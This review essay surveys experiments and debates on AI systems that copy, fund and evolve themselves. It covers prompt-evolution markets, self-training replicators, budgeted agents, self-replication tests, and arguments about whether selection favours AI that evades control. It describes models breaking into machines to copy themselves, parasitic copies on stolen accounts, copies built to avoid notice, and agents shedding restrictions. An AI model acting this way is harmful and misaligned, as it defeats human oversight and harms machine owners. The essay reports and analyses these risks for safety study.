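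Copying is not always harder on an ordinary computer. Many operating systems let a running program duplicate itself with a single request, and a loop of a few bytes can repeat that request until the machine has no room for more copies. But these copies are exact, so they would fill the machine without evolving, like the copies of the game Animal.

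## Experiments with language-model agents that must earn or copy to persist

The organisms in Tierra and Avida were short programs whose own code determined what they did. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the text it receives, which usually begins with a standing instruction called the system prompt. Software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps turns it into an agent. Many agents can share the same weights but have different prompts, notes and files, so there is more than one thing a copy could inherit.

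In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model only revised the competing programs. Three other studies replaced the programs with the models themselves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) let a market determine which system prompts spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) built very small language models that write and train their own offspring. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents internet access and a budget for their own running costs.

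| | Pilgrim and colleagues | Hintze (main experiments) | Masumori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What offspring inherit | a system prompt | a program text, called the genome | nothing, since the study reports no offspring |
| What varies | the wording of the prompt | errors in writing out the genome | the underlying model, memories and self-written files |
| What ends an agent or its line | a balance below zero | offspring that fail to work | an empty budget, in principle |
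| What is scarce | 20 places in the market | computing power and places in the next generation | money to run the model |

### A market that pays for any answer

All the agents in the market ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and differed only in their system prompts. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. It could lose money in one of two ways, depending on the market:

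- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and the length of the answer made no difference.
- In the token market, each token the agent wrote cost one unit (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), and wrong answers cost nothing.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the system removed it and picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units. In a neutral condition without money, the system removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

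In the accuracy market, an agent gained 100 units for a right answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it broke even if 80 percent of its answers were right. Three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a newcomer. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents averaged about 309 tokens, a rate that would bankrupt a newcomer in its fifth round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end, of 20 |
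|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37 to 94 percent | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37 to 10 percent | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38 to 67 percent | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The token market halved token use but also cut accuracy by 27 percentage points, although it did not reward wrong answers. Accuracy fell because Sonnet 4.6 tended to get these sums right when it wrote out its working, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from the markets. The evolved prompts show the same connection. Some in the token market contained the line "Silence is mandatory", and some in the accuracy market included an instruction to double-check calculations.

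The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not told the rule either.

#### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, where nothing selected for it. With only ten runs, the 29-point rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. This may also explain part of the rise in the accuracy market. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, but the number of tokens was not significantly higher, so the longer answers in the accuracy market could be a side effect of rewriting.

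The neutral condition probably overstates how much rewriting contributed in the accuracy market. It replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average, so the neutral prompts had been rewritten more by the end. The token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, which makes its comparison with the neutral condition much fairer. Accuracy fell in the token market even though rewriting seemed to raise it, and this is the study's best evidence for selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

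#### What the market leaves out

The fall in accuracy depends on the customer paying for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone checks the work, but note that in many settings nobody does. They did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, which would be closer to how businesses buy these services. They used only one model and one kind of problem, and adjusted the mutation instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot.

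The agents competed less directly than Tierra's organisms did, because an agent's earnings in this market took nothing from the others. They competed only for places in the population and for the chance to be a parent. The token market never became self-supporting. In the last round the average agent spent 160 units to earn 100, and the population kept going because every newcomer brought 1,000 units from outside.

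The agents also did not copy themselves. A supervising program chose the parents and had their prompts rewritten. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm that measures fitness by profit, which makes it closer to the evolutionary programs that Ray contrasted with Tierra than to Tierra.

### Language models that train their own offspring

Hintze wanted the model to do the reproducing. The simplest way for a language model to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its weights, but that produces exact copies, which give natural selection nothing to work on. He therefore had each model pass on a genome, a text that is also a working Python program. A supervising program, which he called the box, carries out the cycle:

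1. It runs the genome, which defines a small neural network and trains it on the genome's own text.
2. It gives the trained network a fixed opening phrase, and the network writes out the genome from memory, one character at a time.
3. It runs this new text as the genome of the next generation. Any mistakes the network made in writing it are the mutations.

The box never changes a genome, and it prevents offspring from copying a parent's weights directly. The networks have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, which is tiny for a language model, and most of them can only output their genome.

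The first genome was 1,791 characters long. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, wrote it and the rest of the study's code. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest did not work, because almost any random change breaks a Python program. Ray had found the same problem in ordinary machine languages, and Hintze solved it in a similar way, by moving the settings that control training, such as the size of the network, into 48 separate lines of simple sums. An error in one of these lines shifts a setting slightly or has no effect, and the program still runs.

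#### Selection for accurate copying

Hintze then started a population of 100 organisms with a genome that copied itself badly. Each organism had a computing budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training used up *C* trillion of these and each offspring cost one trillion, so an organism could produce

*k* = 40 − *C*

offspring, rounded down to a whole number. The box pooled the offspring of all the organisms and drew 100 at random for the next generation.

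Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among an organism's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 percent. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which fused two settings lines and disabled both. The table gives the figures for one organism of each type.

| Genome | Cost of training, in trillions of operations | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
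| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training require more computation and reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because six times as many of them were exact copies. This fits Wilke and Adami's model, in which a slower type can win if more of its offspring are viable. The population nearly died out before the mutations spread, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms working at all in generations 1 to 3. Hintze reports only one population under these rules, so the result shows that selection can improve such a replicator but not how often it would.

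An earlier population went extinct under a different allocation rule, in which the box chose parents in proportion to how little computation they used to train their networks, without counting their working offspring. A mutation ruined one organism's settings, so that it barely trained its network and used almost no computation. It was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. A sterile program could not take over Tierra's soup in this way, because Tierra adds organisms only when a program produces them. Hintze's rule rewarded low computation even when copying failed, much as the token market rewarded short answers regardless of whether they were right.

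#### What happens to the parts that selection ignores

Hintze also followed three single lineages, keeping the best of a few offspring at each step. Each lineage was a search with one survivor per step rather than a population, but this method let him track a genome for hundreds of steps.

One genome contained a short controller for a simple game, in which a simulated agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The genome's training code deliberately made the network's predictions uncertain for the controller's 64 letters, so most mutations fell there rather than in the copying code. The controller started at about chance level and played perfectly after 107 steps. A conventional search that mutated the controller directly, without a language model, improved about as fast.

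In that lineage, Hintze selected only for success in the game. By step 2, a mutation had doubled the resources needed for each copy, and it persisted. In another lineage, selection for copying with fewer resources reduced the amount needed by a factor of more than 20,000. That genome also carried a story, which shrank by 40 percent, much as useless code shrank in Tierra when organisms received equal slices of processor time. A third genome carried 100 questions and answers that did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of them had changed, and the network answered 84 of the questions correctly.

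### Replicators that switched mutation off

In further experiments, the offspring inherited the network's weights directly. The network wrote a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. This avoids having to train the offspring and lets the network control its own mutation rate. In Tierra and Avida, the system introduced errors whether or not they benefited the organisms.

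Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. He selected for success in the block-catching game, but the average success rate rose only from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them.

Twelve populations at that rate survived by ceasing to mutate. In each, nearly every working organism had come to write the mutating line with a comment sign in the middle, which makes Python ignore the rest of it. These organisms spread because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. But once every organism makes exact copies, the population can no longer adapt. Hintze tried to prevent this by barring organisms identical to their parents from reproducing, but all 80 populations under that rule died out.

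He concludes that evolution in self-copying models may limit itself, because selection favours accurate copying and a language model can copy itself perfectly. But the population in the market experiment evolved because the agents' prompts varied, even though every agent ran on the same unchanging weights. Exact copying of weights therefore prevents evolution only if nothing else that affects behaviour varies and is inherited.

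### What it costs to copy a useful model by training

The tiny networks store little besides their own genomes. To test whether a useful model could reproduce by training its offspring, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small public model with 0.6 billion weights. He first trained it to output a genome. The genome then generated a large amount of text from the parent and trained a new network of the same design on it.

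After training on two billion tokens, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly, but it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. Producing it took about two days on an H200 data-centre processor or three days on a high-end gaming card. A better offspring, trained on ten billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days, and producing 100 of these would take about four and a half years on one gaming card. The measurements cover only one generation, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

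Qwen3-0.6B is also too small to write such a genome by itself. Hintze asked nine leading models to write one, and five produced a genome whose offspring could also reproduce. Two public models with 27 and 31 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the smaller ones he ran did. For now, the models that can design this kind of replicator require far too much computation to copy by training. Copying the weights file requires much less and loses nothing.

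### Agents with running costs

Masumori and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could sustain themselves outside a simulation. Their paper covers about twelve weeks of activity, up to mid-June 2026, by six agents that were still running when they wrote it. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used a Gemma model on a local machine. They could post on social media, write programs, maintain websites and receive payments. Every call to the model drew on a budget, and the researchers defined an empty budget as death.

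At first, the software woke the agents every five minutes, including at night, and each waking cost a few cents. Most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep without accomplishing anything, so the researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it.

The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, which ran out before any of them earned enough to keep going. From May 9, the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. The first outside income came in mid-June, on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of 20 essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the models, which were much worse at finding ways to support themselves than at solving problems they were given. Websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human also kept the agents from earning.

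The study reports no reproduction. The agents did design a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another machine, but it could be used only after the others agreed that the agent's original host was dead. The copy would replace the agent instead of adding to the population. Because of the allowance, no agent was removed for failing to earn money. OpenLife thus had differences between agents and a scarce resource, but no inheritance or selection.

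Its evidence on what the agents would do on their own is also limited. The software originally came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. The researchers removed it in late April and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then became more active without prompting, but several other things changed in the same period, and people still created accounts for them and repaired failures.

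#### Parents that pay for their offspring

Other projects have made reproduction depend on money. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes programs that sell digital images for cryptocurrency. These programs don't use language models. Those whose images fetch high prices can afford more offspring.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) gives exact rules for servers that rent their own hosting. A parent pays for its offspring's first lease and then passes on 40 percent of its remaining Bitcoin. If a server has enough Bitcoin to run for 100 days, and the lease and fees cost as much as 10 days of running, the offspring receives enough for 36 days and the parent keeps enough for 54. The parent reproduces only if it would have more than a set minimum of running time left. It pays the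 whole cost itself, which in this example takes almost half of its remaining running time, whereas in Tierra nearly all of a newborn's processor time came from organisms other than its mother.

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the Phala Network developed, applies a similar idea to language-model agents, each with its own cryptocurrency token. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could have two offspring once the total value of its token reached a threshold, then set at 500,000, and agents that did badly were supposed to disappear. The experiment had produced three generations by then. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that selection in Spore.fun comes from markets and online attention, not from a test chosen in advance. Because token buyers may be speculating, the three generations don't show that the agents earned enough to pay for their computing.

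### Whether AI agents can copy themselves

In most of these experiments, people supplied the copying mechanism. Other researchers have tested whether an agent can install a working copy of itself on another computer.

The UK AI Security Institute divided the ability to self-replicate into separate skills. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced its tests, called RepliBench, in 2025. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but passed many of the individual tests and were improving rapidly. According to the institute, the models did well at obtaining computing power but had more trouble installing themselves on it and keeping their access. In December 2025 the institute reported that success on its tests of such skills had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The institute also pointed out that success on the separate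 tests does not guarantee that a model can carry out the whole sequence.

In May 2026, the American organisation Palisade Research reported results for the whole sequence, in which models break into other computers, copy themselves there and continue from the new copies. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes the study as reportedly the first demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The security experts quoted there doubted that the danger was immediate, because a leading model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and moving them through a monitored network would attract attention.

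Smaller models weaken that objection. The CleverHans research group describes an experimental worm that spreads through a test network and runs its language model on computing power taken from the machines it infects. Avida's parasites similarly ran on their hosts' processor time.

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published results for much weaker hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which tested how well models could spread among household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights (about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence.

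These tests were easier than a real attack. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small self-copying models may be possible soon after. They expect such replicators to be slow, taking days to double in number, but hard to shut down because they would have no central point.

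Anthropic also tested whether copies could benefit from what earlier copies had learned. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that copies of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by their predecessors, and that the success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation. The notes could produce this improvement without changing the weights and without the less successful copies dying out. The organisms in Tierra and Avida had no comparable way to pass on what they learned.

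## What digital organisms imply for AI replicators

An AI replicator is an AI system that can start new copies of itself and obtain the computing power to run them. Tests of self-copying measure whether a model can install itself on another machine. Whether such copies would multiply and evolve as Tierra's organisms did depends on how much processor time each new copy brings, which the allocation rule determines.

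### What nine more copies gain

Suppose ten lineages with one program each share a fixed supply of processor time. One lineage then makes nine more copies of its program, bringing the total to 19 programs.

| How the system divides processor time | Lineage's share before copying | Lineage's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among lineages, as between players in Core War | 10% | 10% |
| Equally among programs, as in Tierra with equal slices | 10% | 10/19, about 53% |
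| By merit, as in Avida, if this lineage's programs have half the merit of the others | 0.5/9.5, about 5% | 5/14, about 36% |
| By payment | what one program can pay for | what ten programs can pay for |

Copying does not increase a lineage's share under the first rule, but increases it greatly under the second. Under the third, the ten programs count as only five, but copying still multiplies the lineage's share by almost seven.

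The result of the last rule depends on how much paid work there is for the copies. Suppose every program spends all its income on processor time. If each new copy earns as much as the original, the lineage ends up with about 53 percent of that time, as in Tierra. If the ten copies share the original's customers, their total income stays the same and the lineage keeps 10 percent, as in Core War.

### Who pays for a new copy

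Ray compared processor time to the energy that living things get from the sun. The comparison suits Tierra, where every newborn automatically gets turns on the processor and nearly all of that time comes from organisms other than its mother.

Tierra gave even a useless program a full slice of processor time until the reaper removed it. Of Tierra's assumptions, this one applies least well to rented computing, where the provider charges whoever rented the machine for a new copy from the moment it starts, whether or not it does anything useful. Suppose a copy costs $50 to set up and $10 a day to run, and earns $12 a day. It needs 25 days to repay the set-up cost. If providers close such accounts after 20 days on average, the lineage loses an average of $10 per copy, and a lineage that copies itself as fast as it can will run out of money sooner than one that doesn't copy at all.

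Subsidies can partly restore Tierra's rule that every new organism gets processor time. A provider does this when it gives every new account free credit, and the researchers did it in the language-model market by giving each new agent 1,000 units.

Stolen computing restores the rule more fully. If a copy breaks into someone's machine, the owner pays for the hardware and electricity, so the copy can keep running without earning anything. The lineage gets more processor time with every machine it captures, but a second copy on the same machine mostly takes time from the first, so the lineage has to keep finding new machines. The owner can also remove the copy, which favors copies that are hard to notice. A copy that uses all of a machine's processor time would probably attract attention sooner than one that uses a tenth of it.

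### Agents that fund their own copies

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent might pay for its own reproduction. They use the title phrase for an AI system that acquires the resources to keep itself running and does not need people to take part in its operation. They expect such agents to develop in four stages:

1. A person pays for the agent's computing and can stop it by cutting off access.
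2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but closing its account still stops it.
3. The agent uses its savings to start copies on other machines, so its lineage can survive the loss of any one of them.
4. The agent also revises its own strategies and code when conditions change.

The second stage requires expected revenue *R* to cover the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed attempts:

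E[*R*] ≥ *C*_model + *C*_tools + *C*_servers + *C*_payments + *C*_retries

The third requires new copies to start faster than other people shut copies down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The second condition, unlike the first, also applies to replicators on stolen machines. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on household devices to take days to double in number. If the doubling time without removals were five days, each copy would produce about 0.14 new copies a day. The population would then shrink if copies survived for less than about seven days on average.

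Qu and colleagues argue that most of the components already exist. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without proving its identity, and some companies accept cryptocurrency as payment for servers and access to models. One developer reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some models reportedly cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, which would leave an agent with that income about $32. But the income and cost figures come from different systems, and a second agent writing similar posts might earn much less.

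The main obstacle for AI replicators is unreliability. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the work to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved since, but an agent can finish a task and still lose money on it, and few tests measure both income and costs. Small mistakes also accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that revises its own instructions can lose abilities.

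Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that running costs are falling. This makes a self-funding agent plausible, but for a population to grow, each copy must also earn a surplus, and there must be enough work for all of them. The OpenLife agents took 85 days to earn their first $5.

How the copies hold their money also determines what selection can act on. If each copy has its own wallet, copies that cannot pay their bills stop, and the more profitable ones multiply. If all the copies share a wallet, the profitable ones support the rest, and selection acts mainly between lineages. The developer could stop a whole lineage by emptying its shared wallet. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps its own wallet but transfers part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect developers to choose the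 shared wallet or the surplus transfer, both of which pay the developer, before they release fully independent copies.

### Cheap copies and large models

When Tierra's organisms each got an equal slice of processor time, they shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. Wasburne, who trained as a theoretical biologist, expects competition to favour smaller AI models too. He bases this on the ecologist David Tilman's *R\** rule. When species compete for one limiting resource, the winner is the one that can still reproduce when the resource is scarcest, because it keeps growing and uses up the resource until the others can no longer replace their losses.

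Paid work could have the same effect. Suppose one type of agent costs $2 a task to run and another costs $1. Both can grow while customers pay $3 a task. As the agents multiply and compete for customers, the price falls, and once it drops below $2, only the cheaper type can still pay for its computing.

The rule assumes that both types can copy themselves, which is doubtful for small language models, as Zhou and Freeman's tests showed. The type that produces more working copies per unit of computing spreads faster. If a small model uses one unit per attempt and succeeds 1 percent of the time, it produces 0.01 copies per unit. A large model that uses 20 units per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time produces 0.03, so it spreads faster. If the small model's success rate rose to 5 percent, the small model would spread faster.

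Selection for low cost without regard to success can also be fatal, as it was for one of Hintze's populations.

AI replicators would also come to use fewer computing resources in a different way from Tierra's programs. A copying error could remove an instruction from a Tierran program and leave it working, but deleting a random part of a weights file usually ruins the model. A replicator would more likely switch to a smaller model that someone else had trained. There is therefore real pressure towards copies that use fewer resources, but how far it could go depends largely on the small models that developers release.

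### Parasites on shared services

Tierra's first parasites were short because they ran a neighbour's copying routine instead of carrying their own. An AI replicator could similarly leave out its weights and send requests to a model on someone else's computer, perhaps through a stolen account. Such a copy might consist only of a small program, a prompt and some notes. It could run on almost any device and would be much easier to move through a monitored network than hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

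This is the best case for expecting parasites, but a Tierran host lost neither its code nor its processor turns when a parasite ran the host's routine. A model service has to use processor time on every request, so its owner has a reason to look for unpaid use and block it. Operating systems also normally prevent programs from running code in each other's memory, as Tierran parasites did.

A parasite of this kind would also depend on its host, just as a parasite in Tierra could not reproduce without a host nearby. If many copies use one company's model, the company can disable them all by blocking their accounts. Copies could reduce the risk by switching among services or carrying a small spare model, but either would lose some of the saving. Tierra gives good reason to expect free-riding wherever services don't check who is using them, but its long succession of hosts and parasites depended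 on code that any neighbour could run.

### Specialists and generalists

In Avida, specialists coexisted when rewards ran out with use and performing an extra function took extra time. Paid work meets the first condition. If too many agents offer translation, their income falls, and an agent that offers bookkeeping can earn more while few others do.

The second condition is less likely to hold for large language models, because the same weights can translate or keep accounts depending on the prompt. A lineage could therefore do many kinds of work with one model, and its copies might differ only in their prompts and notes. Small models have less capacity for several skills, so specialised weights seem more likely on household devices and other weak hardware.

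Pilgrim and colleagues could not test this in their market, because it offered only one kind of task. A better experiment would offer several kinds of task with a limited budget for each, then add a few agents of one type to a population of the others. If each type can increase when it is rare, as the species in Avida could, the specialists are likely to persist.

### Traits that do not help reproduction

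Selection in Tierra removed unneeded code because copying it took time. By the same reasoning, AI replicators might lose the restrictions that developers trained into them, since refusing to break the law does not help a program reproduce.

The simplest version of this argument fails because copying a weights file normally reproduces every weight, and a model trained to refuse illegal work need not have more weights than one that doesn't refuse. A restriction that doesn't put a model at a competitive disadvantage could therefore persist indefinitely.

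A restriction that reduces a replicator's income is more vulnerable to selection than one that does not. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so he expects it to do better in general. He concludes that competition will favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

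Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act even on systems that don't copy themselves, as long as later versions resemble earlier ones. Companies that imitate a successful product also make its design more common, as Microsoft did when it built its Edge browser on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

This answers part of the objection about exact copying. Copies with identical weights can still differ in their prompts, tools and notes. People also keep releasing new models, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that each one adds to the variation that selection can act on.

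Hendrycks bases his argument on the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes made during copying. If *z* measures a trait and *w* is the number of successors an agent leaves, the average of the trait changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* · Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The first term measures selection. It is negative if agents with the trait leave fewer successors, and zero if all agents are identical. The second term measures how far successors differ from their parents, so it is zero if copying is exact.

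Suppose 80 of 100 agents refuse illegal work and leave one successor each, while the other 20 leave 1.5 each. The next generation has 80 agents that refuse and 30 that don't, so the share that refuses falls from 80 to about 73 percent. If developers retrain ten of those 30 to refuse, the share rises to about 82 percent. Deliberate changes can therefore outweigh selection, but developers have to keep making them, and the changes have to reach the agents that are spreading.

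### Breeding or natural selection?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply to Hendrycks that AI development resembles the domestication of animals. The outcome of evolution depends on what is selected and who controls reproduction. At present, developers choose which models to keep, and customers and regulators mostly want systems that are helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems went "feral", meaning they reproduced outside human control.

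*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from the environment without anyone choosing its direction. The paper uses Tierra as an example of an ecosystem. Avida's logic experiments fall in between, because researchers chose what to reward but the organisms reproduced by themselves.

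According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the three researchers consider catastrophe less likely if people breed AI than if it evolves in an ecosystem. But they doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding cattle, because breeders select cattle for traits such as milk production, which don't help the animals escape, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help them evade control.

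Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player but no harder to control. This is a fair reply to the claim that ability alone produces a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while developers build AI agents to write software, spend money and operate other computers. The same gain in ability therefore gives an agent more ways to act outside its instructions.

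The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that in an open ecosystem of models, a company may select for obedience, but platforms that use its models may select for engagement or the evasion of filters, and attackers may select for offensive capability. Boudry replies that these people are still breeders, however harmful their aims, and that diverse breeders tend to produce diverse results, as they have with dogs, so no single selfish type has to prevail.

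That reply is persuasive as long as people choose the behaviour they get, but weaker when they choose an outcome without checking how an agent achieves it. The customer in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market ended up with mostly wrong answers without asking for them. A criminal who kept whichever agents earned the most money could likewise breed for behaviour he had never considered.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a thousand independent tests have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the failure. The tests might also fail to represent ordinary use, as happened with the Avida organisms that behaved differently when researchers tested them.

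Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. Boudry maintains that no AI system has yet escaped selection by people. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which models copied themselves onto other machines, but acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. They argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, and that the stakes justify acting before there is proof. Their argument supports precaution but doesn't show that the move has begun. One useful test would be to ask what determines whether a copy gets more processor time. If a person reviews its work and pays the bill, the copy is still under a breeder's control. If it runs on stolen machines or keeps its own earnings, its processor time depends instead on how well it can obtain computing.

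### Deliberate redesign

Digital organisms changed mainly through random errors, most of them harmful. An AI replicator could study its own code, think of an improvement and test it before copying itself. It could also borrow code that others had published, which Müller and colleagues compare to the way bacteria acquire resistance genes from one another. Results about random mutation may therefore be of little use in predicting how such a system would change.

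Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the two processes mathematically. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation, the environment allows *a* to succeed with probability *p* and otherwise allows *b* to succeed. Individuals that chose the successful action leave offspring, and the rest leave none. If a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*, its long-run growth is highest when *f* = *p*. Any other value lowers its growth per generation, measured as a logarithm, by

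*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

For example, if *a* succeeds 70 percent of the time but only half the lineage chooses it, the loss is 0.082, or about 8 percent fewer descendants per generation than the best lineage would have.

Lo and Zhao then calculate how quickly a population reduces this loss. With natural selection alone, the loss falls only as individuals that already behave well spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. The population adapts faster if individuals learn and pass on what they learn, provided the learning is effective enough. It adapts fastest if each individual also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best. More variants always help, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a limit.

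Redesign could therefore make AI replicators change much faster than digital organisms. It would not necessarily make them better at reproducing, because an agent improves on whatever measure it uses to judge its variants. When Lo and Zhao gave the agents a wrong measure, testing more variants only made them reach the wrong behaviour sooner. A developer could choose a measure that preserves safety restrictions that reduce a lineage's growth.

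But redesigned systems still undergo selection. If nobody controls the supply of computing power, a lineage that gets better at obtaining it will probably become more common than one that gets safer. In Lo and Zhao's model, too, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct a population that follows the wrong measure, though perhaps slowly. Their results are theorems about a simple model, so they give no estimate of how fast any actual AI system would change.

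### Shutting replicators down

Ray's organisms could not escape deletion when the soup filled up, and people can also delete AI systems, close accounts and repair the weaknesses that let intruders in. Boudry considers computer viruses the closest precedent. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe. Boudry grants that some feral AI systems might steal processor time unnoticed, but he expects the security industry to oppose them constantly and defenders to have obedient AI systems of their own.

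Computer viruses are an informative but incomplete precedent for AI replicators. People write and revise most viruses, so the history of viruses mainly shows how human attackers fare against human defenders. Wasburne notes that earlier viruses mostly followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI model can write a convincing message for a particular victim or new code for an unfamiliar device.

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that any control that isn't completely effective selects for replicators that can evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees but expects an arms race instead of a permanent victory for either side.

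How much this matters depends on how many copies survive long enough to reproduce. Suppose there are 1,000 replicators, defenders remove a fixed percentage in each round, and every survivor then makes one copy. Suppose also that one new copy in 10,000 differs in a way that lets it evade removal.

| Removed in each round | What happens to the ordinary type | New copies before it dies out | Chance that an evasive copy appears |
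|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | falls by 60% a round | about 333 | about 3% |
| 60% | falls by 20% a round | about 2,000 | about 18% |
| 40% | grows by 20% a round | no limit | close to certain in time |

Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it is fast enough, because a population that shrinks quickly makes few new copies. Exact copying would make a variant that evades control less likely, while deliberate redesign could raise the chance well above one in 10,000. The example also leaves out improvements by the defenders.

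In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues recommend that the reproduction of AI systems remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Such control is already impossible for public models, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can start another copy. More limited controls could still reduce the number of copies that escape notice. For example, cloud providers could require a person's approval before an agent rents another server.

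In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable limits. Qu and colleagues' two conditions suggest measuring whether a copy's income covers its running costs and whether new copies start faster than people remove them. Only the second measurement matters for copies on stolen machines.
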